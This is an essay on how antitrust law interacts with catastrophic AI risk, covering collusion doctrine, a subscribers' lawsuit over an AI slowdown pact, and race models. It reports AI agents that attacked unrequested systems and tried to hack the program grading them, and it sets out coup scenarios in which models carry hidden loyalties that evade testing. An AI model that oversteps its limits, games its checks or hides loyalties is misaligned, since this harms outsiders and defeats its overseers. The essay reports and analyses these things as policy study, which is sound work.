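# Antitrust and catastrophic AI risk: where competition policy and safety policy conflict or coincide

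## Antitrust law, catastrophic risk and the AI companies

Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, exists to keep rival companies competing, so agreements between rivals to hold back quickly draw its enforcers' attention. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, proposed something close to such an agreement for the sake of safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that the labs should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress, and conceded that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind voiced agreement the same day. Three days later Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies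 that enforce American antitrust law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that lobby for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. Godoy (2026) noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion. Within the week, paying customers had sued the companies.

The labs worry that if one company spends six more months testing a model and its rivals don't, it will lose customers and investors to them. Each lab therefore has a reason to cut safety because it expects the others to, which Amodei calls a "race to the bottom". Ferguson worries that the companies were asking for "barriers to entry" that would protect them from newer competitors, and that an exemption would then let the protected companies collude. By October AI companies had taken their request for an exemption to both Congress and the federal regulators,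 and the Trump administration was dismissing it as "moat-digging" (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, from the legal news service Law360).

### The legal tools

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the oldest American antitrust statute. Its first section outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade", which, read literally, would forbid two people to form a partnership. The Supreme Court held in *Standard Oil* (1911), one of the leading decisions in Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline*, that the Act forbids only unreasonable restraints. Courts have since developed two ways of deciding what is unreasonable, and a judge's choice between them can strongly affect the outcome.

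Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain agreements without hearing any justification. The FTC's public guide to the antitrust laws lists plain arrangements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to charge five dollars a loaf, they can't defend the agreement by arguing that the price is fair or that one of them would close without it. A plaintiff who proves the agreement has proved the violation.

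Other agreements fall under the rule of reason, in which the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Suppose the same two bakeries share the cost of a flour mill that neither could afford alone, and agree on a timetable for using it. A plaintiff must first show that the arrangement substantially harms competition in some market. The bakeries may then answer that it promotes competition, because cheaper flour lets them compete harder. The plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. These cases take years and require expert economists, and many plaintiffs fail at the first step. Three AI labs that agreed to raise their subscriptions to thirty dollars a month would fall under the per se rule, while three labs that wrote a shared test for whether a model helps people make pathogens would very likely get the rule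 of reason. Lawyers disagree about which rule would apply if the labs promised each other to hold back the next generation of models.

Section 1 applies only to agreements. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*'s AI newsletter in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after a security incident. Section 1 does not apply to a company that pauses on its own. It would apply if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused for those two weeks because each had promised the others to do so. Plaintiffs do not need a signed contract, because a court may infer an agreement from what rivals said to one another and then did. Rivals do not break the law merely by behaving alike.

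Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolization, which a single company can commit by shutting out rivals to gain or keep monopoly power. Being large is legal, and so is winning a whole market by making the best product. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, largely by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. In AI, a dominant chip maker that refused to supply any lab that also bought from a rival chip maker would risk the same kind of case.

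Mergers come under section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", the government need not wait for prices to rise before it acts. If one frontier lab tried to buy another, the companies would have to notify the agencies in advance, and the agencies could ask a court to stop the deal based on a forecast of its effect on competition.

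Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition, much as section 1 does. Article 101(3), which has no direct American counterpart, exempts an agreement that improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable to it, and the agreement does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission applied this exception to competing washing-machine makers who had agreed to stop producing their least energy-efficient models, and its reasons included the environmental benefit to society as well as to buyers. The decision offers limited guidance now because, under its 2023 guidelines, the Commission counts benefits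 to wider society only where the product's buyers substantially share in them. Companies also now have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and an authority or court may later disagree. British law has a closely similar prohibition and exception.

### Who can sue

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the FTC enforce these laws for the US government. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and it usually does so for clear offenses such as price fixing. The maximum penalties are $100 million for a company, $1 million for an individual and ten years in prison, and a court can raise the fine to twice the conspirators' gain or the victims' loss. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and under their own states' antitrust statutes. Private businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits, according to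 the FTC, and the Clayton Act lets them recover three times their losses, plus costs and attorneys' fees.

Antitrust damages are tripled, which raises the potential liability for companies that cooperate. If ten million people paid $20 a month for a chatbot, and a court found that an agreed slowdown had made the service worth $2 a month less to each of them for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million. Each company in the agreement would be liable for the full award. FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws*, a guide for businesses, describes the threat of such damages, together with the cost of fighting the suit, as a far stronger deterrent in many cases than criminal punishment.

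A friendly government is not enough, for the same reason. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge an arrangement they have described. The letter does not bind state attorneys general, courts or private plaintiffs such as subscribers, who generally have four years to sue, and a later administration may see things differently. Federal intentions may also be less steady than they once were. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* described a Supreme Court decision that left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reported that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct oversight of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in the early summer of 2026, without a formal announcement.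 How far a lab could rely on a letter from either agency would therefore depend partly on who holds office.

Private plaintiffs can bring an antitrust suit without the government's approval, as customers of the AI companies did on September 18. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued in federal court in Northern California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They say that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and so reduced the value of what subscribers pay for. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint draws on the companies' own public statements. These include Amodei's remark that the labs would need a waiver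 for certain safety conversations and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for one. The plaintiffs still have to prove that three executives made an agreement by publicly endorsing a fourth's essay, and they may well fail. Even so, the companies must pay to defend a case over a plan that, as far as anyone has shown, they had not yet carried out.

### The harms at stake

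The labs want to coordinate because of catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to mass harm. Writers on the subject usually consider three ways this could happen.

The simplest catastrophic risk is misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to mount a large cyberattack or build a biological weapon. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, whether they succeed depends on which safeguards the developer built and how well it tested them.

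Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. The usual example is the 2026 incident that led to OpenAI's two-week pause. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to hack the program that was grading their work. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by the head of one of the AI companies, but it extrapolates from behavior that did occur.

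The third route is concentration of power, which requires neither an accident nor a criminal. A company, a government or a small group could use AI to gain power that nobody else can check, for instance by replacing the many people whose cooperation rulers and firms have always needed. Amodei's September essay includes economic disruption in its short list of risks but not concentration of power, though Amodei's long policy essay in June named the balance of power between state and society as one of five areas that need rethinking. Critics of the labs treat the risk as more central. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asks why anyone should let the industry police itself. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI "will quickly spin out of human control" if private agreements between powerful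 companies govern its safety.

Antitrust has trouble with the first two risks because most of the harm would fall on people who aren't the AI company's customers. A car maker that skimps on brakes endangers its own customers, who can read crash ratings and buy another car, so competition leads to better brakes. If a lab skips two months of testing, its customers get a good model sooner and perhaps cheaper. But if someone then uses that model to help start an epidemic, most of the dead will never have bought anything from the lab, and neither the lab nor its customers had to take their deaths into account. Economists call this an externality. Competition does not reduce it and may increase it, since a lab that ignores harm to outsiders has lower costs.

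Antitrust law weighs effects on competition, such as changes in prices, output, quality, choice and the pace of innovation. Under the rule of reason, a two-month testing agreement has an immediate harm, because paying customers get the product later. The benefit goes mostly to people outside the market, and the test has no obvious way to count it. One of the antitrust experts who answered *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, an American business lobby, objected to any invitation to "offset competitive harm with non-competition benefits". The expert thought the Supreme Court had arguably ruled out such offsetting in 1978, in a case about professional engineers who defended a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure.

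The gap exists, but it is easy to exaggerate. Other experts in the same survey thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation. Companies that buy AI services don't want agents that attack strangers' computers, so some safety is also ordinary product quality, which a court can take into account. But a lab's customers will not fully pay for protection against rare disasters that would mostly harm other people, and the dispute is about this kind of safety.

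The rules on private suits have the same bias. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat*, a merger case also in Justia's outline, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking triple damages must show an injury of the type that antitrust law was meant to prevent. Courts have since applied this principle to antitrust damages generally. A subscriber who got a worse chatbot because the labs slowed down together therefore has at least an arguable claim, but a bystander injured because the labs raced has no antitrust claim and would have to look to ordinary liability law.

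Concentration of power is different because antitrust law and AI safety law share much of the same concern. A rule that stops a company from absorbing its rivals also makes it harder for that company to gain unchecked power. But merger law addresses market power, and a firm could acquire alarming political or military influence without raising prices. Antitrust law also does little about a government that concentrates power in itself.

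### The companies at the end of 2026

Very few firms train frontier models, and most of them are defendants in the subscribers' suit: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. Meta also trains large models. These firms are now large commercial businesses. In August 2026 Kahn reported that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Karpf notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters in a row, and was pitching a potential market of $30 trillion. He infers that Amodei, who proposes to slow the race, is currently winning it. Amodei may still be right, but his company's position explains why an antitrust official would want more than his word.

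The labs depend on a second group of companies for compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of the specialized chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out data centers on a scale that a young company could not build, and all three have put billions of dollars into labs that are also their customers. Google also trains frontier models, designs its own chips and owns part of Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) also lists shared research consortia, pooled computing and joint standards among the ties between AI firms, and attributes the growth of such ties to the speed of development and the cost of inputs. Many of these ties make competition possible, because a lab cannot compete without chips, but they also mean that the supposed rivals already have many reasons to talk.

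Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The strongest now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba and trail the best American models by some months. Open-weight models limit what the leading labs can charge, and they would keep improving during any slowdown that only American companies joined.

Amodei's proposal is practical because so few companies lead the field that a safety agreement among them would be fairly easy to negotiate and check. The same would be true of a cartel, which makes an enforcer uneasy about the proposal. Economists have long observed that collusion is easiest where sellers are few and can watch one another.

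### What the authorities said in 2024, and since

Enforcers had worried about this market well before anyone proposed a slowdown. On July 23, 2024, the heads of the FTC, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, the European Commission's competition arm and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024), which set out three risks to competition. First, a small number of companies might control the inputs that everyone needs (specialized chips, large-scale computing, data and expert staff) and use that control to steer the technology. Second, large digital firms might use their existing power, for example over the channels through which people get software, to protect themselves from AI or to extend their dominance into it. Third, partnerships and investments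 between big firms and AI developers might let the big firms "undermine or coopt competitive threats".

They offered three principles to address these risks: fair dealing by powerful firms, products and inputs that work together, and real choice for customers and for the people whose content trains the models. They promised to look at whether investments were "sidestepping merger enforcement". They also warned that algorithms could help competitors share sensitive information or fix prices.

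The document does not address catastrophic risk. It covers harms to consumers, entrepreneurs, content creators and other market participants, and does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or whether labs may cooperate to prevent either. It comes closest when the four officials promise to scrutinize any claim that making products work together would sacrifice privacy or security. They were concerned about dominant firms that use security as an excuse to lock rivals out, which is a real and familiar tactic. But a lab that refuses outsiders access to a dangerous model for honest reasons would have to make the same claim, and the officials would be just as skeptical of it.

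The statement was never binding, and each authority kept its own powers and freedom to decide. The American officials behind it left office around the change of administration, and the release that announced it, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leaders of Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, European Commission*, is now in the Department's archive with a warning that it may be out of date. European and American officials have spoken separately about safety cooperation. In September 2026 the European Union's antitrust chief said that competition in AI mitigates risk, while a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The same month Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said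 that the EU would bring the labs together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*. The Commission's antitrust chief was therefore recommending competition as a safeguard while its president was offering to help the labs slow development.

The older worries about monopoly remain. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reported at the start of December 2026 that regulators in America and Europe were investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of the AI supply chain.

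## The case that competition between labs raises catastrophic risk

The officials behind the 2024 statement feared that too few companies would compete in AI. Many of the people who build frontier models worry more that competition among the existing labs makes them less cautious. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield laid out this argument before ChatGPT, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI.

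People who make this case argue that safety work takes money and time, because a lab has to test its system, study how people might misuse it, and sometimes shelve a profitable product. The delay hurts most if the first company to market keeps an advantage, perhaps because its customers find switching inconvenient or because it has already hired the scarce researchers. If one lab cuts its testing to move faster, it becomes more likely to finish first and the others become less likely to, so they cut their testing too. The labs then finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous systems.

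Competition that leads labs to cut back on safety has the same structure as a price war, in which every shop would rather keep prices high but each one cuts them. Antitrust law protects price competition because buyers gain from it. Askell and colleagues think competing by cutting back on safety is different because the public loses along with the companies, as it does when factories compete by polluting.

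In an invented example, two labs each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 2 and the careless one gets 12. Whatever its rival does, a lab does better by being careless (12 beats 10, and 4 beats 2), so both end up with 4. Now suppose lawsuits or angry customers cut the reward for being the only careless lab from 12 to 8. A lab that expects its rival to be careful with probability p gets 10p + 2(1 − p) from care and 8p + 4(1 − p) from carelessness, so care is the better choice when p is above one half. Both labs can now get 10, but only if they trust each other. Askell and colleagues list trust as one of five things that make cooperation more likely. The others are a larger reward when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a lab that is careful alone, a smaller gain for a lab that is careless alone, and a worse result when everyone is careless.

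This argument depends on a first-mover advantage, which they admit may not exist in AI. Companies that arrive late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also argue that drug companies, which hurry to market too, don't race to the bottom because regulators, courts and customers already hold them to minimum standards. If that is right, competition is dangerous in AI largely because so little enforces such standards there, which supports regulation at least as much as agreements between companies.

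### The view from inside the labs

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. They said every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

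Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories were a small minority of the workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi relayed figures based on LinkedIn headcounts: 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. Signatories also wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, while a colleague who signed was "not in favor of stopping". Another, Geoff Penington, noted that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues.

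The statement deserves some weight as evidence because these people see how the labs make decisions. But they describe a pressure without giving an example of a lab yielding to it. They also have a stake in the outcome, since a slowdown that bound everyone would also preserve their employers' lead.

In September Amodei went further, arguing that the slowdown should start now. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because models then could not act coherently in the world, and studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were doing more to build their successors. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of working on alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) before models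 reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, continuing access like that of employees, so that they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and pace. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify the other's compliance.

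In the invented game above, embedded evaluators would raise p by giving each lab better grounds for believing that its rivals were being careful. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would achieve some of the company agreement's aims by government order. He had said that a coordinated approach would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab needs that assurance before it will slow down, but an antitrust enforcer would distrust it.

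### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

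In an example where two teams know each other's capabilities, A has 0.9, B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose complete safety, its score would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and B could win with any safety level below 0.7. B would do so, because winning at just under 0.7 is worth almost 0.7 to it, while A's success is worth only 0.5. A therefore lowers its safety level, B responds by lowering its own, and this continues until A's safety reaches 0.6. A's score is then 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and B can beat it only with a safety level below 0.3, which would be worth less than 0.3 to B. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B, so B has nothing to gain by undercutting. A wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

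The more capable team wins, as it would have if both had been completely safe. Both would have preferred that safe outcome, in which A would have had 1 instead of 0.6 and B 0.5 instead of 0.3. To get there, B would have had to promise not to undercut A, and A would have had to believe it. That promise would be a horizontal agreement (one between competitors), and section 1 would apply to it.

The leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If B's capability were 0.75, A's lead would shrink to 0.15, its safety would fall to 0.3, and the chance of disaster would rise to 70 percent. Doubling the enmity to 1 with the original lead would also raise the chance of disaster to 70 percent.

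Armstrong and colleagues then let chance decide the capabilities and varied the number of teams and what each team knows. Suppose capability can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, so that its full range is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution, and enmity is 1. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
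| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams make the race more dangerous, mainly because the leader is likely to have a rival close behind. But when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, an extra team can lower the risk, because the winner is likely to be a strong team that saw no need to take risks with safety.

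Knowing rivals' progress increases the risk because a team that learns it has a close rival cuts its precautions sharply. A team without that information has to choose one level of precaution for every case, and with two teams and these numbers, a small cut would win too rarely to justify the danger. The paper's proposed remedies are to build trust between teams, share technology, agree to step back from the race, and encourage teams to merge. Antitrust enforcers could investigate these same steps.

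The percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real labs, as the zero in the table should make clear. Each team also chooses its safety level once and can't change it after seeing what a rival does, and economists later found that this matters.

### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect the outcome in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models rival states. Luck matters less as a parameter they call decisiveness rises. A side with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 99 percent chance when it is 50. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, the benefit of easing off after discovering that a rival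 is far away outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close. They also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. That seems closer to AI, where a lab in third place can still release something harmful.

The effect of closeness on risk is less simple than the two-team case suggests. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can wait and learn more before they deploy a technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, so a closer race is riskier. But a very hostile laggard that is nearly as capable as the leader will gamble, so everyone is safer if it catches up. The paper compares this laggard to a runner slightly behind near the end of a race, who has a chance of winning only by cutting a corner. It also finds that making a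 technology safer can backfire by tempting states to deploy riskier versions than they otherwise would. On this account, whether a merger or a new entrant makes a race safer depends on the position it leaves the laggards in.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across most mental work. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects to lose by reaching AGI. Consolidation helps in some settings, which is a weaker claim than the 2013 advice to merge.

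In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why. In its model, two firms push a technology forward until each decides to stop for good, and further progress risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because each knows that its own stop will lead the other to stop. Both may race until disaster strikes if the news arrives slowly enough, or if each doubts that the other is rational.

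In September, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) returned to the subject with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at its own rate. In the model, both firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either pattern can sustain itself. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models until release, because a firm that starts racing can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowledge intensifies the race, but in this model knowledge of a rival's progress helps to stop it, because the firms can react to what they see.

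This matters for antitrust because the firms in the model can slow down without an agreement. Section 1 would not apply to a lab that slows down only because it can see its rival slowing. The model's weak point is its assumption that a disaster would end both firms' profits. A lab that expected its business to survive an epidemic started with the help of its AI model would have less reason to hold back.

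### What has happened under pressure

In one experiment, people in a race behaved roughly as these models suggest. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was higher, but they found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players chose the unsafe option more often after an opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they had fallen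 behind. Every player had a competitor, so the experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

The companies' own conduct is more direct evidence, though harder to interpret. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, where they once had months. OpenAI said that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. The same month it revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed and to announce any adjustment.

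Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped its binding commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safety controls. Foxxe Labs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* describes the replacement as a nonbinding framework. Anthropic explained that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. This is probably the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, since Anthropic itself gave its rivals' behavior as a reason. Some months later, its chief executive asked the industry to slow down together.

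Labs can choose caution despite competition, though it may hurt them commercially. OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face attack without waiting for other labs to join it. Outside experts told *Fortune* that the episode may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's policies, at which the company has pledged to stop development until it has better controls. According to Nolan, OpenAI has not confirmed this, though it did deactivate and lock away the research model involved. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly to avoid setting off a race. ChatGPT came out in the meantime, and Amodei thinks the delay hurt Anthropic commercially.

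None of these episodes isolates competition as the cause. Automated tests are quicker, and a company may drop a pledge because it has learned that the pledge was badly written. A lab with no rivals would still face pressure from investors. There is fairly good evidence that competition has weakened labs' promises, but much less evidence on whether it has made any particular released model more dangerous.

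### Racing to the top

Competition should make labs more careful if buyers, employees and investors prefer careful labs. Amodei has long defended a version of this idea, which he calls a "race to the top". In this race, a company that builds carefully and still succeeds shows the others that it can be done, and companies start to compete on safety. He presents his September plan as a way to encourage this. But if the race were working well enough by itself, there would be less need for limits that every company must accept.

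The best evidence that one lab can influence its rivals' safety practices is imitation. Anthropic was the first lab with a responsible scaling policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have similar frameworks. Dubach objects in *Two Anthropics* that large labs facing similar regulatory pressures might have produced similar documents anyway. He also thinks rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic's practices as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. That second point seems doubtful, since companies often copy successful competitors. But they copy what they think made the competitor successful, and it is hard to tell whether safety was the reason.

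Anthropic's customers may be rewarding its caution, but its sales are equally consistent with customers liking the product. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) expects government and business buyers to be more risk-averse than consumers, who often can't judge a model's safety and don't bear all the harm it might do. But even a careful business buyer is mostly paying for a system that keeps its data private and follows instructions, and the dangers to outsiders barely affect the price.

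The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" hint that concern for safety may help a lab recruit. Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times the rate of Google's. Researchers who worry about safety may prefer to work at Anthropic, which would give it an advantage in hiring, or people may find it easier to sign a statement that their chief executive has signed. Neither explanation shows that a rival has improved its practices to attract recruits.

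Insurers look like the weakest of the three. They can charge a careless company more to cover ordinary-sized accidents, but a large AI disaster might cost more than any company or insurer could pay, as Askell and colleagues point out. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a lab worth $1 trillion loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $2 trillion or $20 trillion. Neither the lab nor its insurer has a financial reason to care about the difference.

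## The case that concentrated AI power is the greater danger

Karpf warns that if the law let the competing AI companies coordinate to police themselves, they would write limits that suited them. Hanley and Rao (2026), of the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopoly, more bluntly call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Federal officials have been about as suspicious. Hanley and Rao do not object to safety talks as such, and they propose a way to structure them until Washington has what they would consider real leadership.

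If four labs could lawfully agree on tests and a pace of development, they would probably choose tests they already pass and a pace that keeps a fifth lab behind them. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals already lean this way, because he wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to business, since he is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

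Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators Amodei wants to place inside each lab. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law puts those supervisors there and heavy fines back them up. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who works beside those employees with the same skills and data, but earns a fifth as much, will sooner or later apply for a job at Anthropic. If the evaluator earns as much as the staff, the money will come from people who have invested in the company. Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

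This argument seems right about evaluators who have access only because the company allows it. It is much weaker against evaluators who answer to a regulator, and a statute could create those. Even a badly paid evaluator with no power to stop a release can tell the public things it would not otherwise learn.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the broader case against concentrated AI power in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They use "antimonopoly" to mean all policies that limit the economic and political drawbacks of having few firms, including antitrust law. They worry that if a handful of firms dominated AI, those firms would use their wealth to influence AI rules as well as tax and labor policy. If most people get their information through a few models, the owners of those models will also influence what people discuss.

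Narechania and Sitaraman think governments should act early, and they prefer rules set in advance to antitrust suits brought after the harm. While a technology is new, officials know too little to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, the companies are too entrenched to regulate, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Governments could stop a company from owning neighboring parts of the supply chain, require it to treat all customers alike, make rival services work together, or build a public alternative. This bears indirectly on catastrophic risk, because a government that cannot impose an expensive rule on the labs cannot impose an expensive safety rule either.

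### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a few people using AI to seize power suddenly, in contrast to the slow and familiar influence of lobbying. The scenario closely resembles an AI takeover, because in both cases people build AI that is far more capable than they are. The difference is that in a coup the AI seizes power for the people it obeys, rather than for itself in pursuit of its own aims. Davidson considers this risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected".

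People plotting to seize power have always needed many others to help. Soldiers have to move, officials have to pass on orders, and engineers have to keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, and anyone the plotters recruit might report them. AI that could do all this work would remove both risks, and Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group might get control of it.

The simplest way to seize power with AI needs no secrecy. A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems, perhaps for the good reason that they are cheaper and better at the job, and the systems follow the orders of whoever is in charge. Each replacement leaves fewer people who could refuse an order. Eventually the leader gives an illegal order and the systems carry it out. The obvious defense is to build systems that obey the law instead of a person, before the army depends on them.

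The second is a hidden loyalty. Someone with authority over a training run, such as a lab's chief executive, has the model trained to serve that person's interests in certain rare circumstances and behave normally otherwise, so ordinary tests do not detect the loyalty. The lab then uses the model to help build its successors, which can inherit the loyalty, and sells them to the armed forces and government ministries. Years might pass before anyone uses the loyalty.

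The third depends on exclusive access. Labs usually have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. If those models became better than people at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, a few executives or officials could have the equivalent of an enormous expert staff while everyone else had nothing comparable. They could build up influence gradually until they were able to use force.

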